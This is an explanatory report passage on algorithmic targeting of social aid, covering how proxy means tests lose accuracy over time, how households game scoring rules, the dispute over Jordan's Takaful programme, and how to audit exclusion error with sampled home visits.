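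Soman and colleagues assumed that every interview costs the same, which is reasonable for phone surveys but not for visits to remote villages. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, dropped that assumption for satellite models. In one experiment, they started with a sample from 10 of India's 28 states and set a higher cost for collecting data in the other 18. The first sample gave an *R*² of 0.13 for household consumption. With one of the larger budgets they tested, more interviews in the same ten states raised it to 0.18, while a representative sample of interviews across all the states raised it to 0.33. Picking places at random, regardless of cost, gave 0.29, and buying as many of the cheapest interviews as possible gave 0.16.

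Many of the differences in the other experiments were within the margin of error, and the advantage shrank as remote areas became more expensive. In the Togo experiment that tested this, data from new regions cost at most twice as much as data from regions already sampled. In a district where teams need armed escorts, the cost could be many times higher, and a representative sample might use up the whole survey budget.

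Even so, these results support sending some interviewers to D before sending more to A. Surveying about 24 randomly chosen neighbourhoods in D would be enough for a separate exclusion cap there, and would replace the agency's guess of 30% to 100% with an estimate of need based on data. If no team can enter, the agency can still reserve aid for D and give it to whoever its drivers can reach.

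## Checking a running system against its stated goal

A system that divides aid well in its first year can do it badly five years later, even if nobody changes the code. Families get richer or poorer, new data arrive from some places and not from others, and people learn which answers lead to payment. Managers won't see these changes in the system's records, because the records have the same gaps as the system.

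### How formulas age

Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, measured how fast a proxy means test loses accuracy, using national surveys that covered ten years in four African countries. With up-to-date data, inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4%. Each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points, so after *t* years the expected error is

42.4% + 1.7% × *t*

That gives 51% after five years and 56% after eight. Real programmes typically update their data every five to eight years. If a programme has 200,000 places and as many eligible households, a five-year delay means it misses an extra 17,000 eligible households and pays 17,000 ineligible ones instead.

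The model's weights and its household records both go out of date. Weights become outdated when, for example, cheap phones spread and owning one stops being a sign of wealth. Records become outdated when a breadwinner dies or a daughter finds work. Aiken and colleagues found that old records do about three times as much damage as old weights. Records are also harder to replace, because updating them means going back to every household, while new weights need only a sample survey. After comparing survey costs with the value of misdirected benefits, they concluded that most programmes should update both every one to three years.

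The best targeting method can also change as the results age. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that in Burkina Faso, a proxy means test was initially 14% more accurate than community selection at identifying poor households. According to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022), community selection was ahead after one year, partly because residents had given more weight to traits that predict future poverty. Both methods became less accurate over time, so an agency that uses community selection has to repeat it too.

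### Data follow the aid

Agencies interview the people they help, so places that receive aid also gain data. Suppose early surveys put need at 65% in district C and 50% in district D, but the true figures are 60% and 80%. An agency that can afford to work in only one district picks C. Its follow-up interviews correct the estimate for C to 60%. C still ranks above D, so the agency stays there, and nobody collects the data that would show that D is worse off.

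Staff tend to correct an overestimate of need because it brings them to the district, but an underestimate keeps them away. Retraining the model on the follow-up interviews won't fix this. The model's measured accuracy may even rise, because the new test data come from the district where the agency already works. This adds to the loop between office locations and aid plans that ALNAP describes.

The remedy is to do some interviews in randomly chosen places, whatever their rank. A simple random sample of 100 households in D would probably put need there between 72% and 88%, high enough to move D above C.

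### When people respond to the rules

Formal employment fell in Indonesia after its later cash transfers, but Pritadrajati found no significant increase in people leaving formal jobs, and total employment fell by only about 2%. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings. If families avoid registered work to qualify, having no registered job becomes a weaker sign of poverty, and a formula fitted before the programme began will give it too much weight.

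People can also change their answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led households to under-report them by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned how a programme decided eligibility, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

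A little algebra shows when this harms the ranking. Suppose each unit of some behaviour, *x*, raises a person's score by β, and moving away from their normal behaviour, *x*₀, costs them (*c*/2)(*x* − *x*₀)². If they value each point of the score at 1, they maximise

β*x* − (*c*/2)(*x* − *x*₀)²

which gives *x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*. If *c* is the same for everyone, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount and the ranking survives. If it differs, people who can manipulate cheaply move up. With β = 1, a needier person who starts at 5 and has a cost of 1 ends at 6. A less needy person who starts at 4 and has a cost of 0.25 ends at 8, and overtakes.

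Björkegren and colleagues tested a defence against manipulation in Kenya, with 1,557 people and an app that recorded how they used their phones. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to learn how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts, for example, were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They then built a scoring rule that accounted for these differences, and offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classed them as, say, a high earner. Telling participants how the scoring worked reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, but that of the new rule by only about 8%.

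People can change their phone habits more easily than their roofs, and real aid may be worth far more than 1,000 shillings, so the 8% figure does not predict what would happen with a proxy means test. But it weakens the usual case for keeping the formula secret, because an agency can design one on the assumption that people will know it.

### The dispute over Jordan's cash programme

Secrecy was one of the issues in a dispute over Takaful, a cash programme that Jordan's National Aid Fund launched in 2019 with help from World Bank loans. Takaful is now part of the Unified Cash Transfer programme. The fund applies basic eligibility rules, then ranks the remaining households with a proxy means test. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

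Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) argues that the formula deprives people of their right to social security. It draws on 70 interviews, including 36 with people or families who had applied. The formula used 57 indicators, and owning an old car or using a lot of electricity could lower a family's chances. Poor families often use more electricity because they live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. In one southern village, people said they needed their cars to fetch water, and a local activist had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name to help them.

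The fund replied that it automatically excluded only families with a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200), and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. It refused to release the full list of indicators and weights, which it said were "constantly changing".

Much of this has since come out. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, worked with the fund's data and printed the full model, which analysts had built from a survey of 2017 and 2018. Jordan's official poverty rate has risen since then, from 15.7% in 2018 to 24.1% in early 2022. The programme ranks households by

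max(predicted income, reported income) ÷ household size

and the cut-off is 119.2 dinars per person per month. Taking the higher income catches families whom the formula wrongly scores as poor, but it does nothing for a family whose income the formula overestimates. The programme also has eleven filters to remove households that shouldn't qualify. Both features reduce inclusion error, and neither can reduce exclusion error.

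The fund accepted applications only if the household's stated expenses were no more than about 20% above its income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get the form accepted. The programme can then use an overstated income to rank them.

Household size matters even more. The fund counts only Jordanian members, and a Jordanian woman usually can't pass her citizenship to her children. One widow of an Egyptian man had four children and a household income of 300 dinars, or 60 dinars per person, well below the cut-off of 119.2. The programme counted her as living alone, so if she reported the 300 dinars, her score was at least 300 whatever her other indicators were. She applied three more times after an emergency round of payments ended, and the fund rejected her each time. The programme was applying its own definition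 of a household, so this wasn't a prediction error.

In its reply, the World Bank called Takaful one of the "most redistributive and cost-effective" poverty programmes in Jordan. It said it supports universal social protection while taking account of what each country can afford, and that technology can't replace contact between institutions and people. The Bank's *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* estimates that the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021.

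The Bank's evidence doesn't answer the complaint about exclusion, because a programme can reduce poverty and still miss most poor families. But a few dozen interviews can show only how the formula might have wrongly excluded families, not how many it did. The budget also accounts for most rejections, since with 120,000 places for 400,000 applicants, even a perfect formula would have turned away 70% of them.

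Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the formula with benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children, disabled people and the elderly. It quotes an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, not much more than the 240 million the fund had in 2023, though the cost would pass 2% of GDP by 2035. Human Rights Watch (2024) repeated its objection to narrow targeting in a letter to the directors of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

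Jordan is instead extending the system. According to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024), the government approved a plan to use the registry behind the ranking for five more services, including health insurance and help with energy. A family with a wrong record could then lose several benefits at once. The World Bank (2025) expects 150,000 people to get health insurance through an upgraded formula.

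Nobody can yet work out Jordan's exclusion error from the latest household survey. *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (Alhawarin and Selwaness, 2026) reports that 16% of Jordanian households in the poorest tenth by wealth received social assistance in 2025, compared with almost none in the richest tenth. Some of the other 84% may also have received assistance, because the questionnaire probably missed Takaful, the National Aid Fund's cash transfer programme. The survey found assistance in 7% of all households, but the fund paid 248,912 households that year, according to Zawya's *Jordan*, or about 12% of the total number of households implied by the survey.

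### What each check can detect

An agency can check its list of recipients in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare payments with the ranking | Payments that break the programme's own rules | Every error in the ranking |
| Visit a random sample of rejected households | Eligible families with wrong scores | Families that never applied |
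| Visit a random sample of all homes, including in places without data | All exclusion, whatever the cause | Places that interviewers can't enter |
| Report error rates by level of data coverage | Worse results in thinly measured places | Places with no measured error rate |
| Hear appeals | Mistakes that applicants know about | People who never applied or don't know they can complain |
| Ask the community to review the list | Recent misfortunes and missing neighbours | Differences between villages, and people whom neighbours shun |

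A programme can do well on the first check and still miss many poor households. Janz and Nimeh found that about 2.5% of the Jordanian households that qualified by rank received no payment, and about 1.3% of those that didn't qualify were paid. Both rates measure errors in following the ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, a programme that paid exactly the 200 households its formula selected would score zero on both but miss 43% of the poor.

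The errors staff find on home visits depend on whom they visit and what they look for. Jordan's fund visits applicants to verify their details, and might find that someone who claims to live in a tent has an apartment. During one video visit, an interviewer asked a couple to point the camera at "something messy" to prove their need. Auditors should instead ask every household the same questions, and the interviewer shouldn't know whether the programme rejected the household.

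Reporting by coverage means publishing separate exclusion errors for well-measured and poorly measured places. When the agency in the phone example held a lottery among phone owners, the exclusion error was 50% overall but 73% in district D. Where nobody has measured the error, the report should list it as "unknown", because readers can easily mistake a blank for zero.

A community review is most useful between updates to the records, when they are out of date but neighbours know who has lost a job. Staff can read out the list at a meeting and ask who is missing. They should also offer a private way to answer, since a family the village dislikes may not speak up.

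### Why appeals miss people who never registered

Jordan's fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Yet in a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants didn't know they could give feedback or complain about registration. ITA, an Italian trade news service, reports that a World Bank project in Jordan handled 97.1% of grievances and inquiries on time and that 91% of beneficiaries were satisfied. These are useful measures of service, but the on-time rate covers only people who made contact, and the satisfaction rate covers only people who received benefits.

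In the four-district example, suppose that only people with phones can register, the system wrongly rejects half of the registered people in need, and a quarter of the people it wrongly rejects file an appeal.

| District | In need and registered | Wrongly rejected | Appeals | All people in need without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,000 | 9,500 | 2,375 | 10,500 |
| B | 34,000 | 17,000 | 4,250 | 23,000 |
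| C | 36,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 | 42,000 |
| D | 24,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 68,000 |

*Invented figures.*

D produces fewer appeals than B, although almost three times as many people in D go without aid. A manager who used appeals to decide where to investigate would investigate B before D. Even if every appeal succeeded, 65,000 people in need in D would still go without aid, and 56,000 of them had no decision to appeal.

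### How many households to visit

To estimate exclusion in one district, interviewers visit homes at random, establish which households are eligible, and count how many of those receive no aid. The number of households they need to interview is roughly

*n* = [1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] ÷ *s*

The first bracket is the standard sample size for a percentage, where *p* is the expected exclusion rate and *d* the margin of error at 95% confidence. The second adjusts for neighbours tending to be alike, since 20 interviews in one village provide less information than 20 spread across the district. In it, *m* is the number of eligible households interviewed per village, and ρ measures how similar they are. Dividing by *s*, the share of households that are eligible, allows for interviews with households that turn out to be ineligible.

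The calculation for district D uses a margin of 10 points, ρ = 0.1, and *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With 20 interviews per village and 80% of households eligible, *m* is 16.

*n* = 96 × 2.5 ÷ 0.8 = 300 households, in 15 villages

A margin of 5 points would take four times as many households. By the same calculation, district A, where only 20% of households are eligible, would take about 620 households for a margin of 10 points. Auditing all four districts would take about 1,700 interviews.

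The interviewers must draw the sample from a fresh list of every home in the chosen villages, because a sample from the programme's registry would repeat the error they are trying to measure. They may also be unable to enter some villages. Suppose a fifth of D's eligible households live in those villages and 60% of the rest are excluded. The exclusion rate for the whole district is then between 48% (0.8 × 60%) and 68% (48% + 20%), before sampling error. The agency should publish that range instead of applying the 60% to everyone.

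### A specification for the four districts

The agency can now state its system's goal. It has 100,000 transfers of $100 each, enough for half of the 200,000 people in need. Spending a further 2% of that amount, or $200,000, on data would pay for 4,000 interviews at an assumed $50 each. That covers the yearly audit and leaves about 2,300 interviews for first surveys in C and D.

The budget will leave at least 50% of people in need without transfers, so the agency caps exclusion at 60% in each district. The earlier bounds set a minimum of 57% of transfers for C and D. If the agency reserves that share and chooses recipients there by lottery, 71% of people in need in those districts will go without, which exceeds the cap. If staff instead register people in person and pay only those in need, the figure falls to 59%.

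| Clause | Rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it counts | All 400,000 residents, registered or not, and every member of a household whatever their nationality. Surveys define need, using the same definition every year. | Unrecorded people count for nothing. Past aid or a narrower definition stands in for need. |
| Loss function | Minimise the sum of squared shortfalls from the need line. Until surveys measure how deep need is, each person in need without a transfer counts as 1. No transfer may be below $100. | The system favours people just below the line, or cuts rations to reach more people. |
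| Default for missing data | Reserve at least 57% of transfers for C and D until surveys supply a better figure. Visit households that lack data before rejecting them. Treat records more than three years old as missing. | The agency fills gaps with the average of better-off districts, or relies on an old score. |
| Exclusion cap | No more than 60% of people in need may go without aid in any district. A district above the cap has first claim on the next round of money. | A good overall average hides a bad result in D. |
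| Survey budget | Spend $200,000 a year on data, starting with C and D. Choose some places at random, whatever their rank. | Data follow the aid, and low estimates never get corrected. |
| Audit | An outside team visits randomly chosen homes in every district each year. It publishes exclusion by district and by data coverage, and writes "unknown" where it couldn't go. Appeals and community reviews run all year. | The agency checks only its own list, and people who never registered stay invisible. |
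| Who may change it | Analysts may refit the model. Only a board that includes residents of all four districts may change a clause, and it must first publish who would gain and lose. | Someone changes the goal through a technical setting, and nobody outside the agency knows. |
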